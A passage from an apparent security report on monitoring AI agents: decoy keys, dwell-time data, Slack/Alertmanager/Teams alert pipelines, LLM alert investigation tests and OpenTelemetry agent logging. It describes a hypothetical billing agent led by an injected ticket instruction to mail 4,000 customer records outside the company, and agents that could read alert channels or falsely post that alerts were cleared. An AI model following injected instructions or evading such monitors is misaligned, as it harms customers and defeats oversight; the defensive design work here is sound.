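Most detectors' false-alarm rates are hard to reduce because they have to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same thing, but no harmless task needs the decoy. Suppose again that 10 of the next 100,000 sessions are harmful. Three of those use the decoy, and one harmless session also uses it, perhaps because someone asked an agent to test every key it could find. Three of the four alerts are real, so precision is 75%, compared with 0.9% for the detector in the base-rate example. But the decoy misses seven of the ten harmful sessions, so it can only supplement other alerts.

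It would also have missed the odd billing session, in which the agent used its own valid credential throughout. Fake customer records might have caught it. If 200 of the company's 200,000 customer records were fake, a session that opened 4,000 records at random would have about a 98% chance of opening at least one fake (1 − 0.98^200). On average, it would reach the first after about 1,000 records, or a minute and a half. Ordinary sessions wouldn't open any, because fake customers don't write tickets. But sending the finance department's notice to 4,000 customers probably would, so the company would need an exception for approved bulk jobs.

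### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's first report gives only individual cases. One defence contractor asked for help in early 2009 with intruders who had been inside since early 2007, and at another the oldest traces went back at least two years. Dark Reading's *An Advanced Persistent Threat Reality Check* (2011) reports that most of the 120 victims who had hired Mandiant in the previous 18 months were first hit two years earlier.

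The 2012 edition gives a median of 416 days for cases from 2011. The later figures come from eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* and *M-Trends 2025*, and the 2026 report.

| Year of cases | Median dwell time (days) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2012 | 243 |
| 2013 | 229 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2016 | 99 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
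| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The 2018 edition reported a rise from 99 to 101 days, although the summary of the 2025 edition calls the rise from 10 to 11 days the first since 2010.

Defenders have improved. Organisations found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 6% in 2011. But part of the fall in dwell time comes from ransomware groups, which announce themselves to get paid. In 2025 the attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. Suppose five intrusions last 5, 9, 60, 120 and 200 days. The median is 60. Adding four ransomware cases that each ended after 5 days with a ransom note lowers the median to 5, although nobody has found a hidden intruder any sooner.

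The overall median is a poor guide to the intruders who most want to stay hidden. In 2025, the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant thinks the overall median rose from 11 to 14 days because there were more of these cases.

The figure also depends on whose cases are counted. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares Mandiant's 11 days for 2024 with 7 days from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and 2 from Sophos. The Sophos figure includes customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. Without them, its median was also 7 days.

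Firms can't count undiscovered intrusions, and where old logs are missing, an intrusion may have started before the first surviving trace. Dwell time also doesn't measure harm. If the billing company found its odd session the next morning, the dwell time would be under a day, far below Mandiant's median, but the customers' data would still be gone.

### The case for putting prevention first

Prevention works no matter how fast an agent acts or at what hour, and it is the only thing that helps when an act can't be undone. Restricting the billing agent's replies to the address on file would have stopped the mailing whatever the cause of the session, without producing false alerts. Mandiant itself says in its 2026 report that most successful intrusions still result from basic human and organisational failures, many of which a company could presumably fix. A security team that expects to be breached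 may also put less effort into fixing them.

In remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, an NSA official named Dukes discussed the 2015 intrusions at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected millions of current, former and prospective federal employees. He said the government would have been much better prepared if it had spent a tenth of the clean-up money on good security at the very beginning. He may well be right, but he was speaking after the intrusions, when it was already clear which agency had needed the money.

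People who assume breach generally reply that they want prevention as well. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* says that organisations should keep up their usual efforts to keep attackers out, but that these aren't enough. Microsoft (2019) is confident in its layers of preventive controls, each meant to compensate if another fails, but still assumes breach. A figure from Kutscher supports this position. In 2025 attackers began exploiting newly found software flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before the maker released a fix, and prompt patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch.

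Prevention can also make detection easier. If harmless sessions almost never try to e-mail a new address, a blocked attempt is a good reason for an alert. Mandiant recommends giving staff a fixed set of approved tools partly so that anything else stands out.

Prevention and detection complement each other, but they still compete for money and staff time. Prevention should come first where an act is fast and irreversible, such as sending customer data outside the company. Detection is worth more where the company can't predict what will go wrong, or where the agent needs broad access to do its job.

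### Guidance for agents

Official guidance on AI agents now makes similar assumptions. In its procurement example, the Australian Signals Directorate supposes that an attacker has already taken over one of the agent's tools. The voluntary US practices of October 2026 go further by including the agent itself as a possible intruder in their definition of a control incident.

Intruders can also use an agent or AI tool they find on a victim's machine. Mandiant investigated malware called QUIETVAULT that used a local AI command-line tool to help search for access keys. Mandiant recommends recording what is normal for such tools and watching for unusual prompts or data transfers.

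Limiting an agent's access in advance remains difficult because its actions may be hard to predict, as Booth and colleagues noted. It is fairly easy for the billing company, which could issue a new credential for each ticket that works only for one customer's record and expires when the session ends. A customer with two accounts would then need a person's help.

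## Security alerts in chat channels, from 2013 on

A company that assumes breach depends on someone seeing an alert in time to act. An alert on a dashboard reaches only the person who happens to be looking. An e-mailed alert reaches each engineer separately, so none of them can tell whether a colleague is already dealing with it. The whole team can see an alert in a chat channel and discuss it underneath. Slack, a workplace chat service launched in 2013, also lets other software post messages with buttons, so an engineer can respond to an alert without opening another program.

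Chat is also a quick way to reach the person who set off an alert. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting*, published in February 2016, explains why the company decided to have a bot immediately ask employees what they had been doing. Security engineers could read the logs all day instead, but the volume would eventually overwhelm them. A company could also staff an operations centre day and night, but that is expensive, and its analysts would still have to ask employees the same question.

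### "Was this you?"

Slack illustrates the scheme with an invented command, "flurb", which administrators occasionally need and attackers often use. In the example, Ryan runs flurb on an accounting server. The monitoring system detects this, and a bot sends him a message with the names of the command and the server and a request to acknowledge the alert. He types "acknowledge", then accepts a confirmation request on his phone, and the alert closes.

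An attacker with Alice's stolen key might run the same command. The attacker may also control her Slack account and be able to answer the bot, but doesn't have her phone. If Alice denies the action, or nobody confirms it within a few minutes, the alert goes to the security team, which disables her accounts. Alerts for some actions go to the security team whatever the employee answers.

Dropbox built its own version, Securitybot, and released the code in February 2017. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that Dropbox's engineers got the idea from Slack's post. According to Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot*, the company's security team didn't have time to follow up on every alert. Many came from engineers running ordinary tools such as sudo, which runs a command with administrator's rights. Dropbox thought that ignoring those alerts, though tempting, would set a dangerous precedent.

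Securitybot asks employees for a confirmation and a short explanation, and the security team reads the answers in hourly or daily summaries. Denials go to the team immediately. After an employee confirms a command, the bot stops asking about it for a while, because three uses of sudo in a row in the same context probably come from the same person.

Both companies say the scheme saved their security teams work, but neither published how many alerts it resolved or how often a confirmation was wrong. A confirmation shows only that the employee performed the action, not that they were allowed to, so a dishonest employee can get past the check by saying yes.

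### When the actor is an agent

A bot could ask the hypothetical billing agent the same question, but the answer would be of very little use. The harness's log already shows whether the agent made the call. If a customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction, that ticket would still be in the model's prompt when it answered, and the model might well reply that the call was part of the job. An agent also has no equivalent of Ryan's phone, which is good evidence only because an intruder in his Slack account can't reach it.

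So the question has to go to a person, and it has to change from "Was this you?" to "Did you ask for this?" The right person to ask about a coding agent is the engineer who started it. She knows the task but may not recognise the individual steps, so the message should describe the effect ("Your agent is trying to delete the production database") instead of quoting a command.

A customer sets the billing agent's task, and that customer may be the attacker. The employee responsible for the agent would know whether the finance department had planned a mailing to 4,000 customers, but not what the agent was doing at that moment. It would be better for finance to register the mailing beforehand, with the number of customers, the recipient and the date, so that the detection rule can check for it.

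Slack gave its employees a few minutes to answer, and the billing agent's odd session lasted only six minutes, so asking is useful mainly if the software holds the agent's next risky call until someone replies. The quiet period after a confirmation also needs a tighter limit, because an agent can make a hundred calls in the time an engineer takes to type three commands. One confirmation might cover a single session and a stated number of records. An engineer who runs several agents could get so many questions that she starts confirming without reading them.

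### From rule to message

An alert passes through several steps before anyone can act on it, and a poor setting at any of them can delay or lose it. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, compares measurements with rules and passes the resulting alerts to a companion program called Alertmanager. Prometheus' *Configuration* documents the settings that control how Alertmanager handles them.

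Suppose the billing company's rule fires when one session opens more than 50 customer records. The engineer who writes the rule gives it the severity "page" and adds labels for the agent and the session. A page is an alert that interrupts a named person on duty and repeats or escalates until that person acknowledges it. The engineer should base the severity on what the recipient needs to do, not on how alarming the activity looks.

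| Severity | Example for the billing agent | Where it goes | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A session makes 10 tool calls | Stored only | Someone reviews the totals each week |
| Notice | The mail service refuses an e-mail to a new domain | Chat channel | A named engineer reads it the same working day |
| Page | A session opens more than 50 records, someone uses a decoy key, or the agent's logs stop | Phone of the engineer on duty, with a copy to the channel | Acknowledge within minutes |

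In the odd session, the rule's condition becomes true at the third call and stays true for the remaining 209. The team wants a single alert for all 210 calls. Alertmanager identifies repeats by their labels, so the labels have to stay the same throughout the session. If the engineer made the record count a label, every call would produce a different alert, so the count belongs in the alert's descriptive text.

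Grouping combines related alerts into one message. By default, Alertmanager waits 30 seconds before it sends the first message about a new group, in case related alerts follow. It then checks for changes every five minutes and, if nothing has changed, repeats the message after four hours. These defaults are too slow for an agent. The rule fires about five seconds into the session, so Alertmanager sends the message at about 35 seconds, when the agent has read nearly 400 records.

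The five-minute setting can do more harm. Suppose the company groups alerts by session, and a different rule fires at the six-minute mark, when the agent e-mails the file. The group's next check is at 10 minutes 35 seconds, so the team would hear about the e-mail more than four and a half minutes after the agent sent it. If the company also groups by rule, the e-mail alert forms its own group and waits only 30 seconds. For alerts that page someone, the initial wait should be a few seconds at most.

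Alertmanager also sends nothing if an alert ends before the initial wait is over. This is sensible for a briefly overloaded server, but an agent could finish a harmful session within 20 seconds. If the alert rule covers only running sessions, the alert would then end before anyone was notified. The alert should therefore stay active for several minutes after the session ends.

Another setting, inhibition, mutes some alerts while a related one is active. If the customer database is down, for example, the team doesn't need an alert from every session that fails to reach it. Inhibition is dangerous if the agent can cause a condition that mutes other alerts, so alerts that page someone should be exempt.

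Alertmanager then chooses a destination by comparing the alert's labels with a tree of routes, normally stopping at the first match. A "continue" setting makes it check later routes too, so a page can also appear in the channel. Alerts that match nothing go to the default destination, which should be a channel someone reads. Alertmanager can also mute a route at night or on holidays, which may suit a notice but not a page about an agent that works around the clock.

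### The connection to Slack or Teams

An incoming webhook is a web address that accepts text from a program and posts it in one chat channel. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* explains how to create one. An engineer registers an app in Slack, turns on incoming webhooks, picks the channel and copies the address. Alertmanager can read the address from a file, so the address doesn't have to appear in the main configuration.

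Slack returns "ok" when it accepts a message, but this doesn't confirm that anyone has read it. A webhook can't delete a message after posting it. Alertmanager can update its earlier message or post later news as replies beneath it, but only if it connects through a bot token instead of a webhook. By default, it doesn't send Slack a message when an alert ends, so the team may want to turn on those notifications.

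According to Slack's *Rate limits*, an app may generally post one message per second in a channel. Slack allows short bursts above that rate but doesn't guarantee that it will store or display every message in them. An app that exceeds the limit gets an error and the number of seconds to wait. If every call produced a message, one odd billing session, with 212 calls in 360 seconds, would stay under the limit, but two such sessions at once would exceed it.

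Microsoft Teams has similar limits. Microsoft's *Add incoming webhook* gives a maximum of 28 KB per message and four requests per second. The practical limit may sometimes be lower, which matters because teams most need their alerts during a burst. One user reported on Microsoft's support forum that bursts of 100 to 120 alerts, sent at about four per second, hit a limit after the first 25 (Mahoney, 2024, *Powerautomate (send a card to a teams channel) Rate limit*).

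Microsoft (2024) announced that it would retire the connectors behind the old Teams webhooks, and after several postponements scheduled the shutdown for 18 to 22 May 2026. Alerts to Teams now have to go through a feature called Workflows. According to Microsoft's *Send messages in Teams using incoming webhooks*, users set up a workflow by choosing a template, selecting the team and channel, saving the workflow and copying its address. Messages in the older format still display, but their buttons don't work. A message with buttons needs a newer format called Adaptive Cards, and the workflow needs an extra step to handle the click.

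Each workflow belongs to a person rather than a channel, so if that person leaves the company and there is no co-owner, no one is left to maintain it. A security team should add at least one co-owner to every workflow that carries alerts.

### What the message should contain

The engineer on duty may be asleep, at dinner or new to the billing system. The message has to contain enough for her to decide what to do first. For the odd session, it might read:

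> **PAGE: billing agent opened 57 customer records in one session**
>
> **When:** 14:02:05, five seconds into the session. Still running at that time.
>
> **How unusual:** A normal session opens about 3 records. This rule's limit is 50.
>
> **On whose behalf:** The customer who wrote ticket 48213. No registered bulk job matches.
>
> **E-mails sent so far:** None.
>
> [Open the trace] [Read the instructions for this alert] [Suspend this session]

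"57 records, normally about 3" is much easier to judge than a number of standard deviations. The ticket number shows where the request came from, and the line about bulk jobs addresses the most likely innocent explanation. The engineer can see from the line about e-mails that she can probably still prevent the harm.

The message leaves out the customer's name and the text of the ticket. Anyone who needs them can open the trace, which should require its own login. Including the ticket text would also let an outsider write part of a security alert, including a link for the engineer to click.

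The "Suspend" button should send a request to a separate service that checks who clicked, asks that person to confirm on their phone, and records the action. The agent must not be able to press the button or cancel the request. If a suspension is easy to reverse, the person can suspend the agent first and read the trace afterwards.

Someone who acknowledges an alert takes responsibility for it, but the problem may not be over. Alertmanager relies on paging services to handle acknowledgements. One of them, Pushover, by default repeats the notification every minute for an hour unless the user acknowledges it. If the engineer doesn't respond within, for example, three minutes, the service should call a second person. But the odd session would be half over by then, so some alerts need software that stops the agent without waiting for anyone.

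### Tuning a rule

Engineers should run a new rule on past logs before it can page anyone. Suppose the 50-record rule flags 46 of the billing agent's last 100,000 sessions. They read those sessions and find 38 approved mailings, 4 business customers with many linked accounts, and 4 harmful sessions. The rule's precision is 4/46, or about 9%. If the rule exempts mailings that finance has registered, 8 alerts remain and precision rises to 50%. At a thousand sessions a day, those 8 alerts amount to about one page every twelve days.

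This test measures false alarms much better than missed attacks, because the results would omit any harmful session that opened fewer than 50 records. To test detection, engineers can simulate a mass reading of fake customer records and check whether the alert arrives.

Once the rule is live, whoever closes an alert should label it as harmful, harmless or undecided, with a short reason. The team can then calculate precision for each rule instead of one average for them all. Precision calculated from only a few alerts can be misleading, though. If a fifth of a rule's alerts are real, there is still an 11% chance (0.8^10) that the first ten are all false. The chance that the first 30 are all false is about 0.1%. People may also label alerts carelessly, so a second person should recheck a sample.

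In *Slack Audit Logs and Anomalies*, Slack advises customers not to treat a single anomaly in its logs as an incident, and suggests ways of combining several. Unusually heavy downloading by an unfamiliar program may indicate a tool that copies data in bulk. If the network address is also unfamiliar, someone may have stolen the employee's session. A fourth download anomaly in a day is also worth a closer look if no employee has ever caused more than three.

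Slack also lets customers exempt trusted network addresses. Exceptions like these reduce the number of alerts in a channel, but people forget about them. If the billing company exempts a mailing contractor's domain for one job and never removes the exemption, the agent could send files there years later without triggering an alert, when someone else may own the domain. Every exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Alertmanager's temporary mutes, called silences, expire.

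A team should retire a rule if its alerts take up time and never lead to any action. A rule that never fires takes up no time and may still be worth keeping. For example, a decoy key might go unused for ten years before an alert on its use reveals an intruder.

A channel can also be quiet because alerts aren't reaching it. Slack returns an error if someone has archived the channel, an administrator has restricted posting, or the webhook is no longer valid. A company that missed the Teams shutdown might have noticed only that its channel was quiet in May. To catch such faults, a test session can trigger an alert once a day by deliberately breaking a harmless rule. A separate program then checks that the alert reached the channel and contacts someone by another route if it didn't. Once a month, the engineer on duty should also receive a test page and press the button.

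### How alert channels fail

The most common failure is that nobody reads the channel. When an alert goes to twenty people, each may assume that another will deal with it. One named person should be responsible for the channel on each shift, and the team should regularly check how many alerts got no reply. If notices go unanswered for weeks, moving them to storage at least stops them from hiding the others.

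Alerts can also spread secrets. Slack's 2016 bot repeated the employee's command in its message, which is convenient, but commands sometimes contain passwords. A tool call's arguments may also contain customer data or access keys. A chat channel often has more readers than a log store, and a webhook can't delete a message after posting it. The software that writes the alert should therefore include only fields from a fixed list of safe ones, because software that copies everything and tries to remove the secrets will eventually miss one.

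A webhook address must be kept secret because anyone who has it can post to the channel. LevelBlue's *Slack phishing attacks using webhooks* reports that a search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found 130,989 public results containing Slack webhook addresses, though some were presumably duplicates or no longer worked. SonarSource notes that a Slack webhook lets an outsider post in a channel but not read it, and names phishing and spam as the main risks. In an alert channel, an outsider could post a false alert with a malicious link, or hide a real alert among hundreds of fakes. Slack looks for leaked addresses and revokes them, which protects the channel but also stops the company's own alerts until someone installs a new address.

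The chat service may also be down, or an attack may force the company to shut it off. Urgent alerts should go through a separate service that can telephone people, and staff need a list of phone numbers that they can open without logging in to the company's systems.

Many companies now let AI agents read and write chat messages, which creates another problem. An agent with access to the alert channel could see which of its actions had set off alerts. It could also falsely post that an engineer had checked an alert and found nothing wrong, either because it had followed instructions in a ticket or because it had misunderstood its job.

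Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) lets new commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved read only 15 messages a minute. But the limit doesn't cover apps that a company builds for its own use, and even an app under the limit could read every alert in a channel that gets ten a day. The alert channel should therefore be private, with no agents as members. Agents that work through an employee's account need particular attention because they can read whatever that employee can. An acknowledgement of an alert should count only if a person confirms it on a separate device.

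### How overloaded are analysts?

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) gives the usual account of alert overload, in which analysts can investigate only some alerts, staff leave, and real incidents are more likely to go unnoticed. The paper cites earlier research for this and does not study analysts itself. Slack and Dropbox describe the same problem from experience, also without numbers.

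If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, ten alerts a day take an hour and forty minutes, and a hundred take almost 17 hours. One analyst working an eight-hour day would leave at least 52 of the hundred uninvestigated. Her judgement might also get worse as the number of alerts rises, but that is harder to measure. A company could test it by mixing simulated harmful sessions into the queue on busy and quiet days and comparing how many she catches.

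### Slack's automatic response

One way to reduce the load is to let software act on some alerts without an analyst. Slack launched such a feature, Anomaly Event Response, for large customers in February 2025. In *Building Slack's Anomaly Event Response*, Slack lists six kinds of activity that it covers:

- access through Tor, a network that hides a user's location
- excessive downloading
- bulk copying of data with automated tools
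- a session whose technical details don't match its earlier ones
- an unexpected number or pattern of requests to Slack's programming interface
- client software that identifies itself in an unexpected way

The limits for some of these, including downloads, depend on each organisation's own history, since a normal day's downloading at one company could be alarming at another. When the system finds an anomaly of a type the customer has chosen to act on, it signs the user out of every active session and records the reason in the audit log. The user always gets an e-mail. The customer can also have a notice sent to the organisation's owner and its security administrators, and someone who holds both roles gets only one copy.

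Slack says these automatic sign-outs shorten the time between detection and response from hours or days to minutes. It hasn't published how many of the people it signs out had done nothing wrong. A false alarm does little harm because an innocent employee can log in again, so a higher share of false alarms is acceptable than for an action that is hard to undo. The system also checks earlier events so that it doesn't repeatedly sign out the same legitimate user.

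An AI agent that works in Slack through an employee's session could easily match several of the six patterns, because it might send many requests, use an unfamiliar client and read messages in bulk. Signing the employee out would stop the agent from using that session, whether it was harmful or useful, but wouldn't affect its access to other systems, such as the billing database.

### Can models take over the investigation?

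Anomaly Event Response handles a few well-defined patterns. Most alerts need someone to gather evidence from several logs and judge what happened, and companies have begun to give this work to language models. To test how well models do it, Eilertsen and colleagues invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from a web server. One set of logs covered an attack that included repeated attempts to guess a password, and the other came from the same server at a quiet time.

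In each investigation, a model received the alert and a summary of the network logs, and chose up to four prepared database searches. It could add one search of its own, and it always ran a keyword search of the text logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for another round. Each of four models ran the investigation 100 times on each set of logs. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each verdict.

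| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: uncertain | Attack: benign | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: uncertain | Quiet: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 85 |

Eilertsen and colleagues also tried the verdict step alone, giving the models only the alert and the summary. None of the 400 runs identified the attack, so the models needed the searches to reach a correct verdict. The paper describes all the models as calling the attack benign, but its results show "uncertain" in 264 of the runs.

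All 100 runs used the same logs, so the encouraging percentages measure how consistently a model judges one attack and one quiet half-hour, not how often it would be right about others. The instructions also told the models to look for repeated login failures, and the attack logs contained 286 of them. The four models were small or cheap, and better ones now exist, so the results may well understate what models can do today, though a stronger model would still need to be tested on more than one attack.

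In the earlier base-rate example, 100,000 sessions produced about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 real ones. If Qwen3's rates held for the billing agent's alerts, which is a generous assumption, the model would close 850 of the false alerts, saving about 140 hours of work at ten minutes each. It would also close 3% of the real ones, or about 0.3, which is roughly one missed incident a year at a thousand sessions a day. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on what the incident is and whether the analysts would have caught it, since overloaded people miss incidents too.

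GPT-5-mini would close no alerts, because it called every quiet run uncertain. It called every attack run malicious, so its verdicts could still help decide which alerts to read first. Letting a model rank alerts is less risky than letting it close them, because a real alert that it ranks too low stays in the queue.

Slack's security engineers use agents to investigate their own alerts. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a prototype from May 2025 that was little more than a 300-word prompt. It sometimes connected evidence from different sources very well, but at other times it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so the engineers split the work into separate model calls, each with one task and a fixed output format.

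In the current version, a "director" agent asks questions of four "expert" agents, which cover access, cloud systems, code and known threats. A "critic" agent checks the experts' findings against the tool calls that produced them, scores their credibility and builds a timeline from the most credible ones. The director then asks another question or writes the report. The experts use the cheapest models because they read the most data, and the director uses the most expensive.

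In Slack's published example, a suspicious command was part of a legitimate monitoring job, but a related process had exposed a credential in its command line. The expert agent had judged the credential handling secure. The critic agent noticed the mistake, and the director agent made it the focus of the report. Slack's staff passed the problem to the team that owned the service. A person checking only the original alert might have missed it, because no rule covered it.

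Slack chose this example itself and gives no figures for how often the agents are wrong. The critic is also a language model, so it might sometimes make the same mistake as the expert. Slack says its engineers on duty now supervise these investigations instead of gathering the evidence themselves, though people are still responsible for the result.

An investigating model also reads text that attackers can write. If a ticket contains an instruction that misled the billing agent, the investigator will read the same instruction in the trace. Eilertsen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The investigator should therefore have read-only access to the logs and be unable to acknowledge or close pages.

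Models can already take over much of the searching and can probably help prioritize alerts for people to read. The case for letting them close alerts that no one has read is weaker. A company could test this by having a model and an analyst judge the same alerts independently for a few months. Because real incidents are rare, the company would also have to add simulated ones. If the model closed none of 30 simulated incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 simulated incidents without a miss, and they would have to vary as much as real incidents do.

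## What to record about an AI agent, from 2023 on

Investigating an alert requires a record of the activity behind it. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test, none of the models identified the attack until they could search the logs. Developers have had decades to settle on what web servers should log, but much less time to do so for AI agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists open-source tools that record model calls and agent activity. The oldest of these, such as Langfuse and OpenLLMetry, date from 2023.

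### Early proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to inform governments, companies and the public about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. An agent identifier marks a request as coming from an agent, and can point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's goals, its permissions and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and doesn't have to store anything. An activity log keeps inputs and outputs for later investigation.

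Chan and colleagues wanted logs from both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose tools it uses. The agent company's logs can show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool companies' logs can show more of what the tool did. Logs might also have to outlast the agent. If a company used an agent to hire staff for years, a bias in its choices might become visible only long afterwards, perhaps after a newer agent had replaced it. The paper offered these measures as options that needed more research and didn't call for companies to adopt them at once.

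*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which is an advantage over human employees. An employee would find it tedious to write down every file she opened, but software can do it with almost no overhead. Developers still needed to agree on what to record.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, traces and measurements. Its work on generative AI consists of conventions that fix the names and meanings of fields, and libraries that produce the records. Without shared names, a rule that searches for "tool_name" finds nothing in a log where the same field is named "function".

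The conventions divide a session into timed spans. An ordinary session of the hypothetical billing agent might look like this:

```
invoke_agent billing-agent           9.4 s
  chat                               1.8 s
  execute_tool lookup_customer       0.2 s
  chat                               2.1 s
  execute_tool lookup_payments       0.3 s
  chat                               3.6 s
  execute_tool send_email            0.5 s
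  chat                               0.9 s
```

The agent span covers the whole session. Each "chat" span is one call to the model, and each "execute_tool" span is one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the fields for each type of span.

| Span | Main fields, where available | Fields that someone has to turn on |
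|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Messages |
| Model call | Model requested and model that answered; tokens in and out; why the model stopped | Standing instructions, full prompt, output, list of tools |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description; call identifier; type of error | Arguments, result |

A token is a piece of text, about four characters long in English.

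The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. In June 2026 version 1.42 moved all of these conventions to a separate repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

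Renaming a field can disable an alert without anyone noticing, because a rule that looks for the old name stops matching. OpenTelemetry asks software that uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep its existing names unless someone opts in to the new ones. This protects old rules, but two agents at the same company may then use different names for the same thing. The company can translate all records into one set of names as they arrive, keep the originals, and note which version each came from.

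OpenTelemetry does not record prompts, responses, tool arguments or tool results by default. It gives three reasons: they are often large and expensive to store, regulations may restrict them, and a company may want fewer people to have access to them than to ordinary operational data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the same default in the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, which sends only details such as model names, token counts and durations until a user turns on content recording.

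With these defaults, the trace of the odd billing session would still show that the agent made 211 customer look-ups and sent one e-mail, and that its prompts grew with every call. But it wouldn't show which customers the agent looked up, where the e-mail went, or what text led the agent to send it.

### Ten signals

The table ranks signals by the importance of the question each one answers and by how hard the answer would be to find elsewhere. The last column describes the conventions as of spring 2026.

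| Signal | Question | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and delegated authority | Which agent acted, for whom, and who allowed it? | The agent's name, identifier and version, but not who allowed the action |
| 2. Instruction | What text led to the action? | Only with content turned on |
| 3. Tool name and arguments | What did the agent ask for? | Name by default, arguments only with content turned on |
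| 4. Result | Did the call work, and what came back? | Errors by default, the rest only with content turned on |
| 5. Data volume | How much did the agent read or send? | No field for tool calls |
| 6. Destination | Where did the data go? | No field for tool calls, though the arguments may contain it |
| 7. Credential use | Which key or token did the request use? | No field |
| 8. Refused attempts | What did the agent try to do without success? | A type of error, if the software treats a refusal as one |
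| 9. Changes to the agent's settings | Is this still the agent that the company tested? | A version number, if someone updates it |
| 10. Cost and duration | How much time and computing did it take? | Times and token counts, but not money |

The most serious gap is delegated authority. The name "billing-agent" identifies the software, but not the customer's ticket that started the session or whether anyone had approved a mailing to an outside domain. None of the changes Greptime lists for version 1.41 fills this gap. Research prototypes have it too. Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging and describe only three that record permissions. They explain that software can observe an operation directly, but someone has to attach the permission to it.

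The billing company can fill the gap itself. When a session starts, the harness copies the requester from the ticket system and the approver from a list of approved tasks, and adds both to every record. It must not take either from the model's output, since the model could repeat a false claim of approval from a ticket. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, also provides tokens that name both the person a request is for and the program making it, so the database can log both. If one agent starts another, the new session needs the original requester's name and the first session's identifier.

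OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for database and web requests can supply some of the missing volumes and destinations. The server address field in the model-call span records the address of the model's server, not that of whoever receives the data.

Refused attempts can easily go unlogged. If the harness blocks an e-mail before it reaches the mail service, the mail service won't log it. The harness should therefore record the attempt, its destination, and the rule that blocked it.

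The log should record changes to the agent's settings, including the old and new settings and who changed them. These changes include new tools, wider permissions, edits to the standing instructions and notes that the agent saves for later sessions. A change made in one session can affect the next. For example, if a saved note contains the wrong address for billing exports, a later session may send data there even though its own ticket looks harmless.

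Cost and duration come last because they rarely explain anything. They are still worth recording, since they contain no customer data and are usually already available.

### A record of the mailed file

The harness could write this record when the odd session emailed its file. Names that begin with `gen_ai` come from the conventions, and the company chose the ones that begin with `billing`.

```
time                        2026-09-14 14:07:58 UTC
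duration                    0.9 s
trace_id                    7c1e4b90d2f84a6e9b3350a1c8e6f274
span_id                     5f02a9c4e71b8d36
parent_span_id              19d7c3a0b46e82f5
gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.agent.name           billing-agent
gen_ai.agent.version        3.8
gen_ai.tool.name            send_email
gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_212
billing.sequence            424
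billing.requested_by        customer 90417, ticket 48213
billing.authorised_by       support policy 12 (replies to customers)
billing.bulk_job            none registered
billing.instruction         content store, item 48213-1
billing.arguments           content store, item 48213-424
billing.destination         parcel-files.example (first use)
billing.records_sent        4,000
billing.bytes_sent          412,600
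billing.credential          mail-7c1e4b90
billing.decision            allowed by rule mail-3
billing.settings_changed    no
billing.result              accepted, message m-20931
billing.session_tokens_in   11,700,000
```

An investigator can see from this record alone that something is wrong. The policy covers replies to customers, but the agent sent 4,000 records to a new domain, and finance had registered no mailing. The token count is also very high. Ordinary sessions are short and use about 26,000 tokens, but the harness resends the whole session with each model call, so the count rises quickly as a session gets longer.

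The record contains no customer names or addresses. It holds only references to the ticket and the tool's arguments, which are kept in a separate content store. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because the company can then restrict access to the content more tightly than to the rest of the log.

### Joining the logs

The trace identifier connects this record to other systems' logs. The harness generates it at the start of the session and sends it with each request. In web requests, the standard `traceparent` header carries it along with the identifier of the current span. Other kinds of requests need different methods.

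| Log | How it gets the identifier | What it adds for the odd session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Generates it | Ticket 48213, 211 look-ups and one e-mail |
| Customer database | The harness puts it in a comment on each query | 211 queries, which returned 4,000 records |
| Cloud account | The harness puts part of it in the name of a temporary credential | When the harness obtained the credential, and which services accepted it |
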